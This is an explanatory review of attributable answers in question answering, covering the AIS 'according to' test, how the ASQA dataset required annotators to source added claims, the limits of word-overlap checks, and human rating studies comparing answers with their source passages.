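# Attributable answers in question answering: requiring a source passage for each added claim, and checking it

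## What it means for an answer to be attributable to a source

An answer is attributable to a source if a reader of the source would agree that, according to it, the answer is true. Historians and journalists have long worked to some version of this standard. It became a research topic in computer science once language models began to write fluent answers of several sentences, some of them partly invented, and readers had no quick way to identify the invented parts. One response is to require sources while the answer is being written. Annotators writing answers for ASQA, a dataset of long answers to ambiguous questions, had to supply a Wikipedia passage for whatever they added to the material they started with. Another response is to have a system cite its sources and then check whether they support its answer.

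Wikipedia strongly influenced both approaches. Under its verifiability policy, as it stood in April 2024, readers must be able to check that an article's contents come from a reliable published source. The editor who adds material is responsible for showing this, and does so by citing a source that directly supports it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) took the term "verifiability" from Wikipedia for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, their audit of search products that write cited answers, but they ask for more than Wikipedia does. Wikipedia's no original research policy lets an editor write that Paris is the capital of France without a citation, because sources plainly exist and nobody is likely to object. Such a statement is "verifiable, even if not verified". Liu and colleagues want a source for every statement a system makes about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic",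 because systems make mistakes and what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another.

### Long answers, passages and the corpus

A long-form answer combines or explains facts over several sentences, whereas a short answer would be a name or a date. The corpus is the body of text from which its sources may come, such as all of English Wikipedia on a particular day. A corpus that large can't be read in full for each question, so most systems begin with retrieval, a search step that finds a few passages likely to be relevant. The language model then writes the answer with those passages in its input. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers and found that this design was the most common. Other systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards.

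A checker tests whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that someone who accepts the passage would conclude that the claim is true. Researchers commonly label the passage as supporting the claim, refuting it, or not containing enough information to decide. Programs trained to assign these labels, called entailment models, now do much of the routine checking of citations.

Terminology in the field is loose. Of the papers Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, 75% aim to "cite" evidence, 62% to "attribute" text to it and 13% to "quote" it, with many doing more than one. Roughly, a citation is a marker that points to a source, a quotation reproduces some of the source's words, and attribution is the broader practice of linking a text to the evidence it is based on.

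Attribution is easier to check against a named, dated corpus than against the whole web. The best evidence for naming a corpus comes from *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), which moved eleven existing datasets onto a single copy of Wikipedia, the 5.9 million articles of 1 August 2019. The original datasets had relied on different versions of Wikipedia, or on other text altogether. Petroni and colleagues searched the chosen copy for the passages behind each answer and, where they found no close match, removed the example from the development and test sets. This removed 18% of that data on average. Some of the loss may reflect their matching method, which relied on overlapping words, but it suggests how quickly "Wikipedia", without a date, comes to mean different texts. With a dated copy, the writer, the reader and the checker all look in the same place. Someone who cannot find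 support for a claim in a bounded collection also has some reason to think the support is absent, which is much harder to conclude about the web.

Even within a named corpus, more than one passage may support an answer. Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries and one of the eleven datasets, originally came with a single Wikipedia page for each question. After Petroni and colleagues had annotators look at further passages, the average rose to 1.57 pages per question. A checker who accepts only the page the original annotator chose will therefore reject some good evidence.

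The size of the passage also matters. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs its answers with verbatim quotations from web pages. They argue that a short quotation allows "faster and more specific appraisal" than a link to an entire page, which seems right, since a single date can be hard to find in a long article. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, however, 43% of papers cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs and 12% cite single sentences.

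### The "according to" test

The most careful definition of attribution comes from a Google team, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call the property "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS. It applies to a sentence *s* that a system produces in a context *c*, where the context consists of the conversation so far and the time *t* at which the system produces the sentence. The sentence has the property if four things hold:

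1. The system supplies, along with *s*, a set of parts *P* of some corpus *K*. The parts might be paragraphs or single sentences.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context, meaning that a reader can tell what would have to be the case for it to be true.
3. The meaning of the sentence, written out in full, is a standalone proposition: a declarative sentence that a reader can understand without the conversation, given only the time *t*.
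4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*", where the written-out version takes the place of *s*.

Linguists call the written-out version an explicature. Any paraphrase works if it is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence in its context.

Rashkin and colleagues illustrate the definition with a short conversation. A user asks what George Harrison's first solo album was, and the system replies that it was *Wonderwall Music*, from November 1968. The user asks how old he was at the time. The system answers, "he was 25 years old", and supplies a paragraph from Wikipedia. According to that paragraph, Harrison lived from 25 February 1943 to 29 November 2001, and his debut solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. Here *K* is Wikipedia and *P* is the paragraph.

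The answer is interpretable because the earlier turns establish who "he" is and which moment the user means. If the system had replied "the band was The Beatles", nobody could tell what "the band" referred to, and the evaluation would stop there. Rashkin and colleagues tell their raters to ignore the source while they work out what the answer means, because readers will otherwise use the source to fill the gaps in a vague sentence.

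Written out in full, the answer is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out." Adding only the name would not have been enough, because "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't specify when. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is a standalone proposition because the time of utterance completes its meaning. Judged against the same paragraph, that sentence is attributable in December 2021 but would not have been in 2010. A question such as "Have you heard that album?" is clear but makes no claim, so the definition does not cover it.

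The test is whether it is fair to state that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph doesn't state his age, so the reader has to work out that he turned 25 in February 1968 and was therefore 25 throughout November 1968. The reader also has to take "his debut solo album" to mean Harrison's album. Rashkin and colleagues accept both steps and judge the answer attributable.

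In their other, less clear-cut example, the passage gives running times for three films: 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. The claim is that the full running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy is 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the passage does not identify these films as the trilogy, and it mentions the theatrical edition only for the first, although all three have longer editions. A reader who knows the films will fill in the missing information almost without noticing, but one who does not, and who applies the test strictly as instructed, could reasonably refuse to call the claim attributable. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that the "generic hearer" is an idealisation, and in their own rating study they put each example to five people.

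Wikipedia's policy on original research makes a similar distinction. It permits routine calculation, including the two operations at issue here, adding numbers and working out a person's age, but forbids joining two sourced facts to suggest a conclusion that no source states. One of its examples joins the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace to a count of 160 wars since the UN was founded, which implies a failure that neither fact establishes. The AIS definition has no such explicit prohibition. It allows some reasoning across several passages and leaves the hearer to decide when that reasoning has gone too far.

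An answer is attributable only if the source supports every part of the sentence. If a passage states that the New York subway opened in 1904, raters must reject the answer that it opened in late 1904, because the passage lacks that detail. They must also reject an answer that six basketball players won four All-Star Game MVP awards each if the passage states that two of them won four and the rest won three, because the passage contradicts the claim. These are different failures in entailment terms, but both receive the same verdict of "not attributable".

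### Supplied, supported and true

Three separate questions apply to a claim: whether the writer supplied a source, whether the source supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. A yes to one is weak evidence of a yes to the others.

A program can check that a source is present. It can also guarantee that quotations match the source word for word, as GopherCite did by restricting what the model could write inside quotation marks, but this doesn't ensure that the quotations are relevant. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite answered Saturday 17 March 1977 and quoted a stanza with no date in it. Raters judged the answer plausible but unsupported.

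A source can also support a claim that is false. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a plot summary of *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported. Menick and colleagues measured how often this happens on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. When people rated the answers with their quotations, 59.3% passed as supported and plausible. When people rated the same answers without the quotations, 22.2% passed as true and informative. The gap would presumably be much smaller on ordinary questions. Unlike raters who apply AIS, the raters who judged support were told to reject any answer they knew to be false. Their comments suggest that they could see the claims were not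 literally true but passed them anyway because the quotation matched.

The reverse case, a true claim without support, is probably more common in everyday use. The New York subway opened in October 1904, but a passage that gives only the year doesn't support the claim that it opened late in the year. Menick and colleagues point out that a system which must quote its evidence will struggle to answer that Red Bull does not give people wings, because hardly anyone has written this down. It does better at correcting the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains, which is popular enough that others have published rebuttals. Negative claims are generally difficult to support. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher" from documents, a writer would have to check the occupations of every president.

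A passage can also support a claim that the system wrote without using that passage. Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the system used the passage, and finding out whether it did requires different kinds of experiments.

### What the requirement rewards

The case for requiring sources is that they divide the work of checking a claim between the model and the reader. Menick and colleagues point out that without a source, users must either trust a model's claim blindly or verify it themselves. With a short passage attached, a person who knows nothing about George Harrison can check a claim about his age in under a minute, because they only have to decide whether the passage supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. People with different background knowledge are more likely to agree on this narrower question.

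Judging answers by attribution rewards agreement with the corpus, even where the corpus is wrong. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) measures one kind of mistake, contradictions within English Wikipedia. A language-model system searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions to 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44 of the facts, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3%, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. This is a lower bound on contradictions, since the system will have missed some. It does not measure how much of Wikipedia is false, because a contradiction does not show which side is wrong, and an error that no other article contradicts is not counted. The same method found contradictions for 4.0% of examples in AmbigQA, the collection from which ASQA takes its questions.

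When Wikipedia contradicts itself, a passage can support a false claim. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table of the dukes wrongly dates the creation of the title to 1492, the year he was born. By the same test, a writer who gives 1492 and cites the table has as much support as one who gives 1515 and cites a passage with the correct date. In FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims labelled against Wikipedia, Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims marked as supported could have received the opposite label if the annotator had found a different article.

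Rashkin and colleagues reply that the quality of the source is a separate measurement. They instruct raters not to consider whether the source is correct or trustworthy, a question their guidelines call clearly important but assign to another task, and their paper describes attribution as "necessary but not sufficient" for good generated text. Wikipedia's editors faced a similar complaint. Their policy page used to contain the phrase "verifiability, not truth", which some people took as an admission that truth did not matter. The Wikipedia essay "Verifiable but not false" rejects that reading. Unlike Rashkin and colleagues, Wikipedia includes source quality in the rule itself, since only reliable sources count and editors may not use Wikipedia articles as sources for other articles. Datasets that use Wikipedia as their corpus therefore trace claims only as far as its articles, while Wikipedia's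 own editors would check the sources those articles cite.

The reply seems sound as an account of measurement. If a checker mixes support with truth, nobody can interpret the resulting score. Keeping them separate makes errors traceable, so anyone who doubts the 1492 date can go to the table and correct it. The reply is weaker when a system is trained to produce supported claims, because the training can reward a false claim that has a source over a true one that nobody has written down. Measuring source quality separately changes this only if someone does it and gives the result weight, which is difficult. Menick and colleagues considered restricting a system to a list of trusted sources but judged it infeasible, since even good sources contain errors and no list would cover everything people ask about.

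## How ASQA asks its writers for a source passage behind each addition

The question "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two correct answers: Charles X until 2 August, and Louis-Philippe I from 9 August. Someone who doesn't know the period would want both names, and to know that a revolution came between them. For *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) collected paragraph-long answers to 6,316 questions of this kind, and asked the writers to show where in Wikipedia they had found anything they added. This requirement covered only part of each answer, because much of the answer came from material the writers received at the start.

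### From question to answer

ASQA's questions come from AmbigQA, an earlier dataset of questions with short factual answers. AmbigQA's annotators split each ambiguous question into disambiguations, which are more specific questions paired with one short answer each. Of the 14,042 questions, 7,207 were ambiguous according to at least one annotator. Stelmakh and colleagues dropped 417 of these that had more than six disambiguations (the maximum was 46), because so many would be hard to fit into a coherent paragraph. They later dropped another 474 because their own annotators doubted the disambiguations, although some of those doubts may have come from misreadings.

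For the French question, the annotator's screen showed:

- the question itself;
- two disambiguations, "Who was the ruler of France until 2 August 1830?" (Charles X) and "Who was the ruler of France after 9 August 1830?" (Louis-Philippe I);
- the titles of three Wikipedia pages that AmbigQA's annotators had visited, one on Louis-Philippe and two listing French monarchs and heads of state;
- two context passages from Wikipedia, one about the revolution that forced Charles X to abdicate and one about the swearing-in of Louis-Philippe.

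Annotators wrote the long answer in a large box next to this material. They also had a smaller box with the instruction to "copy and paste supporting sentence(s) from Wikipedia", and a field for a link to the page. Each piece of knowledge needed its own box, and annotators could add as many boxes as they liked.

The finished answer first says that Charles X, born Charles Philippe, Count of Artois, was king from 16 September 1824 until 2 August 1830. It then says that urban riots led to the July Revolution, that Charles abdicated, and that Louis-Philippe was elected king and took the oath on 9 August. Most of this information was already on the annotator's screen. The accession date and the riots are not in the context passages, at least as Stelmakh and colleagues shortened them for print, so these appear to be the additions for which the annotator had to supply a source.

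A program chose the context passages. It went through the following steps for each disambiguation:

1. It took the Wikipedia pages that AmbigQA's annotators had visited and kept every paragraph that contained the short answer.
2. It compared those paragraphs with the specific question by TF-IDF similarity, a measure based on shared words that gives more weight to rare ones.
3. It showed the annotator the best match if the similarity was above a threshold, and otherwise showed nothing.

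Stelmakh and colleagues set the threshold by looking through examples, aiming to avoid showing annotators irrelevant paragraphs. Only 45% of disambiguations had a context passage. For the other 55%, the annotator saw a short answer and a list of pages, but no supporting text. Annotators did not have to find a source for the short answer, because they had not added it themselves.

When Stelmakh and colleagues gave annotators only the questions, for a sample of 200, their answers contained 51.8% of the expected short answers, compared with 98.4% for annotators who also had the disambiguations. Part of the gap may reflect preparation, since Stelmakh and colleagues mention in their preprint that they did not train annotators specially for this version of the task. The difference still suggests that most of the factual core of an ASQA answer comes from AmbigQA, and the rule about sources does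 not apply to that core.

### Instructions and training

The instructions follow four criteria for a good answer. A complete answer contains every valid short answer in an appropriate context. A comprehensive answer has enough detail for the reader to understand why the question is ambiguous and how the short answers relate to each other. A fluent answer is coherent and well written. An attributable answer is "grounded in an underlying source of information", in this case Wikipedia.

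A more comprehensive answer takes more work to attribute. Explaining how two short answers are related usually means adding facts, and the annotator has to find and copy a passage for each one. An annotator who wanted to save time could add less, or add something easy to source, such as the definition in the first sentence of a Wikipedia article. The released data contain many of these easily sourced additions.

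Annotators began their training by reading a short version of the instructions and answering three sample questions on their own. The researchers then held a video session to go through the full instructions and discuss the mistakes in the sample answers. Finally, the annotators took a five-question exam, which the researchers marked by hand and returned with personal feedback. The sample answers varied widely in quality, and some left out whole disambiguations, but Stelmakh and colleagues found the exam answers consistently good. All 27 trainees joined the project.

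The annotators worked on the task full time, for $17.80 an hour. They could spend up to an hour on a question and took 15 minutes on average, or about $4.45 per answer. The researchers reviewed answers and sent feedback throughout, partly so that annotators would have no incentive to put in less effort after passing the exam. Annotators could also set aside a question they were unsure about and ask for advice in a shared document, where they would get a reply within a day. The researchers collected one answer for each of the 4,353 training questions and two answers, written by different people, for each of the 1,963 development and test questions.

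### How the project checked the requirement

Stelmakh and colleagues describe only one automatic check, which is for completeness. The interface warned annotators if a short answer was missing from their text, and they could override the warning if they had used an equivalent wording, such as "4 seasons" for "four seasons". The paper mentions no similar warning for an empty passage box. The researchers reviewed answers as the work went on, but they do not describe comparing them with the passages.

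As evidence of attributability, Stelmakh and colleagues counted shared words. For each answer, they combined the disambiguations, the context passages and the annotator's own passages into a support document, averaging 225 words. They then calculated ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the answer's words that also occur in the support document, which came to 92%. Without the disambiguations, the documents average 172 words and the share falls to 78%. They take these figures to show that ASQA "satisfies the requirement of attributability".

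The figures don't fully support that conclusion. Some of the overlap is built into the task, because annotators had to include the short answers, which also appear in the support document. Removing the disambiguations only partly corrects for this, because the program picked each context passage for containing the short answer. Words such as "the" and "was" will also match almost any English text. Stelmakh and colleagues do not report how much an answer overlaps with an unrelated document of the same length, so it is hard to know how impressive 78% is.

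A more basic problem is that the count ignores how the words fit together. The same paper's error analysis contains an example, though the error was made by a language model, T5, rather than an annotator. Stelmakh and colleagues gave T5 the question "Who won the mayor race in St Petersburg, Florida?" and five passages retrieved by a search system. According to the passages, the incumbent, Rick Kriseman, won re-election in 2017 against Rick Baker, a Republican former mayor. T5 wrote that Kriseman won in 2016, when there was no election, and that "republican former mayor rick baker did so in the 2017 mayoral election". Of the twelve words in that clause, all but "did" and "so" appear in the passages' titles or in the parts of the passages that the paper prints. The clause therefore has a word overlap of 83%, higher than the average for ASQA's human answers without the disambiguations, even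 though the passages contradict it.

T5's next sentence, that Kriseman defeated Baker with 51.62% of the vote, is correct. Swapping the two names would make it false but would not change its overlap.

The count can also understate support, because a faithful paraphrase loses credit for every word it changes. The 22% of words that do not match may well be harmless. The figures show that the answers and the support documents are about the same things, but neither high nor low overlap shows whether the documents support the answers. Checking that requires reading both or running an entailment model on them, and Stelmakh and colleagues do not report doing either for the annotators' answers.

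### What the scores measure

Stelmakh and colleagues also designed a score for systems that attempt ASQA's questions, the Disambiguation-Rouge or DR score. It is the geometric mean of two quantities:

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

To calculate Disambig-F1, a separate reading-comprehension model reads the system's long answer and uses it to answer each of the disambiguated questions. For the French question, it would have to find Charles X for the period until 2 August and Louis-Philippe for the period after 9 August. The formula is

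Disambig-F1 = (1/N) Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ φ(ŷₖᵢ, yₖᵢ)

where N is the number of ambiguous questions, nₖ is the number of disambiguations for question k, ŷₖᵢ is the short answer that the model extracted, yₖᵢ is the correct one, and φ is a measure of how well their words match. ROUGE-L, the other quantity, is based on the longest sequence of words that the system's answer shares, in the same order, with a human reference answer. Where there are two reference answers, the better match counts.

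The DR score is the geometric mean of ROUGE-L and Disambig-F1, so it penalises a system that does well on only one of them. A dummy system that repeats the question eight times has a ROUGE-L of 15.3 out of 100 but a Disambig-F1 of 0.2, and its DR score is 1.5. T5 with five retrieved passages has a DR score of 32.1, and the human reference answers have 61.8.

None of this scoring involves a source. A system's answer can score well if it names both kings and resembles the reference answer, even if it adds an invented detail about the riots. Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledge that Disambig-F1 only measures whether the required information is present. They still expect some false additions to reduce the score, because extra text lowers ROUGE-L and can cause the reading-comprehension model to make errors. The same penalties would apply to a true, well-sourced addition that the reference answers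 don't include.

The human ratings don't measure attributability either. The researchers compared six sets of answers to 45 questions, four from systems and two from people, without knowing where each answer came from. To rate completeness, they checked how many of the disambiguated questions an answer resolved. They also chose between pairs of answers on comprehensiveness, fluency and overall impression. The DR score correlates at 0.95 with overall impression, which is encouraging for its intended purpose, but a rater could form that impression without looking at a source.

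Stelmakh and colleagues used the annotators' passages in one experiment. They gave T5 the full support document, as if a perfect search had found it, and Disambig-F1 rose to 59.2, from 26.4 with five retrieved passages. The input also contained the short answers, so the improvement is weak evidence that the passages were good. Unlike ASQA, the later benchmark ALCE scores citations. It reuses ASQA's questions but has systems supply their own citations.

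### The passages in the released data

ASQA's training and development data are public, and the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists every field in a record. The long answer is a single piece of text, accompanied by a list called "knowledge" in which each entry has a passage and the title of a Wikipedia page. Annotators filled in a separate box for each piece of knowledge, but no field links a passage to a particular sentence of the answer, so a checker has to work out from the content which claim each passage is meant to support.

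Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ASQA* reproduces one record in full. The question is where the Civil Liberties Act places the blame for the internment of US citizens. AmbigQA has two disambiguations for it. In one, the act blames "the people of the United States" by apologising on their behalf, and in the other, it blames the government by making it pay reparations. Neither has a context passage. The annotator supplied one passage, the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the act, which describes it as a federal law granting reparations to Japanese Americans whom the government had interned during the Second World War. The answer repeats this sentence almost word for word and then explains both ways the act assigns blame.

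Only the first sentence of this answer passes the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues. The rest, which is the part that answers the question, fails because the passage doesn't mention an apology or blame of any kind. The annotator seems to have followed the rule by sourcing the sentence they had added. The claims that most needed a source came from AmbigQA, and no passage in the record supports them.

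Annotators did not strictly need to source the short answers supplied to them, even those that had no context passage. In the hundred or so training records on Hugging Face's *ASQA* page, such short answers repeatedly go unsourced. An answer about the first *Ice Age* film gives its release date, 15 March 2002, but the annotator's only passage describes *Ice Age* as an American media franchise. An answer about the brightest star in the sky names Sirius, but the annotator's passage is about the Sun. Some annotators did more than the rule required. For a question about the last execution in Pennsylvania, the supplied date had no context passage, but the annotator went beyond the page that AmbigQA had listed and found a passage in the article on Gary Heidnik that gives the date of his execution.

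A context passage may not support the answer either, because the program that chose it looked for matching words. For a question about who played Daisy Duke in the 1979 television series *The Dukes of Hazzard*, the program chose a paragraph in which Catherine Bach and two other stars of the series turn down small parts in the later film. The paragraph includes the right name but not the character Bach played.

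A few records have clearer faults:

- On when marriage equality became legal in Australia, AmbigQA gives 7 December 2017 as the date the legislation passed. The annotator wrote that same-sex marriage "became legal" on that day, and supplied a passage according to which it has been legal since 9 December.
- An answer about the television series *Bunk'd* comes with a page title but no passage. It gives two different dates for episode 42.
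- An answer about how Australia powers its towns and cities comes with a passage on hydropower jobs in Tasmania, and no page title.
- An answer about when the *Harry Potter* stories take place begins with the publication date of the first book, which looks like an addition, but the list of passages is empty.

An empty list is not always a fault. The answer about the Rose Bowl, an American football game, also lists no passages, but it follows the context passage closely and may not add anything that needed a source.

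The Australian marriage record is the most instructive of these because neither a word count nor a check that a passage is present would detect its error. The annotator found a relevant and accurate source and copied it correctly, but treated the day parliament passed the law as the day it took effect. Anyone who compared the answer with the passage would notice the mistake.

These examples don't show how common such faults are. No later audit of ASQA's passages appears to exist, so the share of answers that their own passages support is unknown. An audit would be fairly straightforward, since the record includes each passage's text and raters could apply the AIS test to it directly. They would have to decide whether to hold an annotator responsible for the short answers, and the Civil Liberties Act answer would fail only if they did.

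The records don't include the version of Wikipedia the annotators used. One passage mentions the death of the psychologist Albert Bandura on 26 July 2021, and several contain footnote numbers or bits of pronunciation guides left over from a web page. This suggests that annotators copied from the live site, at least some of them after that date. Because the records keep the text of each passage, a checker can still read it after the article is edited. But they don't show the rest of the page, so a checker can't tell, for example, whether another paragraph contradicted the passage at the time.

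### Other ways of collecting sourced answers

Stelmakh and colleagues consider ELI5 the closest existing dataset to theirs, but the people who wrote its answers did not use its support documents. In *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) took 272,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with its highest-voted answer. They then built a support document for each question from a July 2018 copy of the web, without using the answer. They searched for the question, kept the 100 most relevant pages, and picked out the sentences worded most like the question. The final document has 15 short passages, each with a sentence of context on either side, and averages 858 words.

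Fan and colleagues read 500 of the questions together with their answers and documents. They judged that 65% of the documents contained a complete answer to the question and that 92% contained relevant information. Both figures are about the question, and a document can answer a question well without supporting what a particular Reddit user wrote in reply. One user, asked how jellyfish function without brains, added that some of them live for only a couple of hours and that they are over 95% water. A search for text that resembles the question isn't especially likely to find support for either claim, and the parts of the document that Fan and colleagues print are all about nerves and brains. Stelmakh and colleagues also report a figure of 92%, but theirs is a share of the words in an answer, so the two can't be compared.

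Despite its gaps, ASQA's procedure is better suited to attribution, because annotators who paste in a source passage have at least seen it and chosen it with the answer in mind. ASQA's answers are also more consistent. Two people's answers to the same question have an average ROUGE-L of 49.6, compared with 16.9 for ELI5, although Stelmakh and colleagues caution that the shared disambiguations may inflate the agreement.

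The KILT collection of Petroni and colleagues later added Wikipedia passages to ELI5's answers as well. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022) contrasts these passages, added after the answers were written, with WebGPT, an OpenAI project whose annotators had to base their answers on documents from a search engine. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a simple text-based browser in which a person searched the web and quoted useful extracts. The browser stored each extract with the title and domain of its page, and the person then wrote the answer from these references. Nakano and colleagues collected around 6,000 such demonstrations, 92% of them for ELI5 questions, and trained a version of GPT-3 to imitate them. The trained model puts reference numbers in its answers, so a reader can tell which extract to check for which sentence.

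ASQA's interface would let annotators write from memory and look for a source afterwards. WebGPT made this harder by requiring its annotators to collect at least some evidence before they wrote. But WebGPT's sources could come from anywhere on the web, so a reader has to consider how reliable each one is, as well as whether it supports the answer. WebGPT's instructions asked for trustworthy references but left the choice to the annotator.

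*WebCPM* (2023), a Chinese dataset built on web search, did not require its annotators to use every fact they had collected, but they had to record which ones they used in the answer. ASQA has no equivalent record. Its annotators gave a passage to support each addition, but the records don't show whether they learned the fact from that passage or found the passage later to satisfy the rule.

In *ExpertQA*, people correct sourced answers instead of writing them. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited specialists in 32 fields, with formal education and at least three years of work experience in their field, and asked them for difficult questions from their professional lives. Six systems, including GPT-4 and Bing Chat, wrote answers with citations. The specialists then checked answers to their own questions sentence by sentence, marking whether the evidence supported the sentence, whether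 the sentence was correct, whether it needed a citation and whether the source was reliable. They also revised the sentences to make them factually correct and supported by the references. The dataset contains 2,177 questions with revised answers.

This procedure fills the main gaps in ASQA's. Specialists judge each sentence with its evidence, and label support, truth and source quality separately. They check sentences that answer the question as closely as those that add further information. Malaviya and colleagues also checked the labels by judging 60 engineering and 60 medical questions themselves, and agreed with the specialists more than 85% of the time on most properties.

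It also has drawbacks. The specialists started from wording and sources that systems had chosen, and a person editing a fluent draft may let through a claim they would not have written themselves. Specialists can also find it hard to be sure of a fact in the time available. They marked only a little over half of the sentences as definitely correct, and Malaviya and colleagues asked them only to do their best to make the revised versions true.

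## What human raters find when they compare answers with sources

Nobody appears to have asked raters to compare ASQA's answers with their source passages, but Rashkin and colleagues did this for human-written texts from four other datasets and for the output of 18 systems. In two of the datasets, the human-written texts were attributable less often than the output of any system.

The four datasets cover different kinds of writing:

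- QReCC contains conversations made up of questions and answers. Raters compared each answer with a passage from a document.
- Wizard of Wikipedia contains conversations in which one speaker can see facts from Wikipedia. Raters compared that speaker's reply with a single Wikipedia sentence.
- CNN/DailyMail contains news articles with short summaries, which raters compared with the article.
- ToTTo contains tables with one-sentence descriptions, which raters compared with the table and its headings.

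Rashkin and colleagues took 200 examples from each system and 200 human-written reference texts from each dataset.

### How the raters worked

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, rated the answers. They had no background in linguistics, and the researchers trained them for this task. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items, the annotators had to justify every rating in writing, and the researchers used these justifications to find common mistakes and revise the instructions. The annotators also collected difficult cases, which the researchers resolved and used to expand the guidelines.

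For each item, the rater first saw the text and any earlier turns of the conversation, but not the source, and said whether they could understand all of it. Some outputs failed this step, such as one system's answer of only "ginger" when a user asked how the members of the Wildhearts met. If the rater could understand the text, they then saw the source and judged whether it fully supported all of the information.

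Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source at first was crucial for keeping raters strict about vague sentences. The percentage of attributable texts covers only those that raters could understand, so a model can score high even if raters understood few of its answers. Raters understood only 43.0% of the answers from the smaller version of the language model T5, tested before any training on QReCC. They judged 82.6% of those attributable, a score close to the best result, but only about 36% of all its answers were both understandable and attributable.

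Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole texts, and one unsupported detail was enough for a text to fail. They chose whole texts because two statements can each match an article but misrepresent it together, for example if a summary puts events in the wrong order. However, longer texts have more chances to fail. If each sentence in a three-sentence summary has an independent 81.5% chance of being supported, the whole summary will pass only 54% of the time. The human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries scored about 54%, so the articles may still have supported most of their sentences.

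Raters also had to ignore whether an answer was relevant. When asked what era the British Invasion in music happened in, T5 listed the Beatles, the Rolling Stones and other groups at its forefront. The answer passed because the passage supported the list.

### Systems that never saw the source

If the ratings measure whether the source supports an answer, models that aren't given the source should score poorly. Rashkin and colleagues tested this with two sizes of T5, trained on QReCC but given only the conversation. Raters judged 25.2% of the smaller model's interpretable answers attributable, and 21.8% of the larger model's. Models of the same two sizes that also received the passage scored 87.9% and 87.2%.

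The ratings are good evidence that raters did not simply approve plausible text. In one case, a user asked which other album the Verve had released besides *A Northern Soul*. The smaller version, without the passage, repeated a remark about the band's turmoil from earlier in the conversation. The remark sounds informative, but the passage is about a later album, and all five raters rejected the answer.

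However, this test is easy. It shows that raters can distinguish systems that have the source from systems that don't, but it doesn't measure how often they would notice one wrong date in an otherwise faithful answer.

The scores of 22% to 25% are also well above zero. Rashkin and colleagues don't analyse the answers that passed, but T5 could have got some of them right from its earlier training, from the conversation or by luck. The system wrote each of these answers without seeing the passage that supported it, so a high attribution score alone doesn't show that a system used its sources.

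### Why human-written texts often fail

The table gives the percentage of interpretable texts that raters judged attributable.

| Dataset | Human-written references | Lowest and highest system |
|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | 91.0% | 85.1% and 88.6% |
| QReCC | 87.8% | 21.8% and 87.9% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 54.1% | 87.2% and 99.4% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 15.6% | 19.8% and 92.4% |

Rashkin and colleagues suggest that the scores were low because nobody had specifically told the writers to be as faithful as possible to the source. The crowd workers who wrote Wizard of Wikipedia received documents to enrich their conversations but could use them as they liked, and the dataset's designers wanted replies that were engaging as well as informative. In one conversation, a speaker mentioned growing up in Kentucky, and the other replied that their own parents were from there and that they had visited a few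 times. The source sentence only describes where Kentucky is. The reply suits the conversation, but an encyclopedia could not support its claims about the speaker's parents and visits.

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) found much the same in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, a separate audit in which two linguists compared 200 replies from the Wizard of Wikipedia training data with the facts the writers had been shown. The linguists classified 24.1% of the replies as fully supported, 19.7% as unsupported and 42.3% as a mixture. Most of the rest were supported but unhelpful or out of place in the conversation, and a few were vague remarks such as "Sounds good". Crowd workers who judged 4,000 replies found some unsupported content in 74.4% of them, compared with 62% in the linguists' sample.

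Many replies were mixed, which Rashkin and colleagues' yes-or-no question would not reveal, because it gives a reply with one added detail the same result as a reply that ignores its source. Dziri and colleagues also sorted the replies by what the speaker was doing. About half of those with unsupported content disclosed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. Many others added facts, which could be true or false. Like Rashkin and colleagues, they attribute the unsupported content to the workers having little incentive to stick to the facts on their screens, so some drew on their own knowledge or even invented a persona.

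The CNN/DailyMail summaries were originally bullet-point highlights that journalists wrote to accompany their articles. Rashkin and colleagues noticed that these highlights sometimes rely on a headline or picture, or on what regular readers already know. For example, one summary mentions that Blackpool are bottom of the Championship, the second tier of English football, but the article reports only that the club is in talks to sign an Austrian defender and expects to be in League One next season. The journalist may have assumed that sports readers knew the standings.

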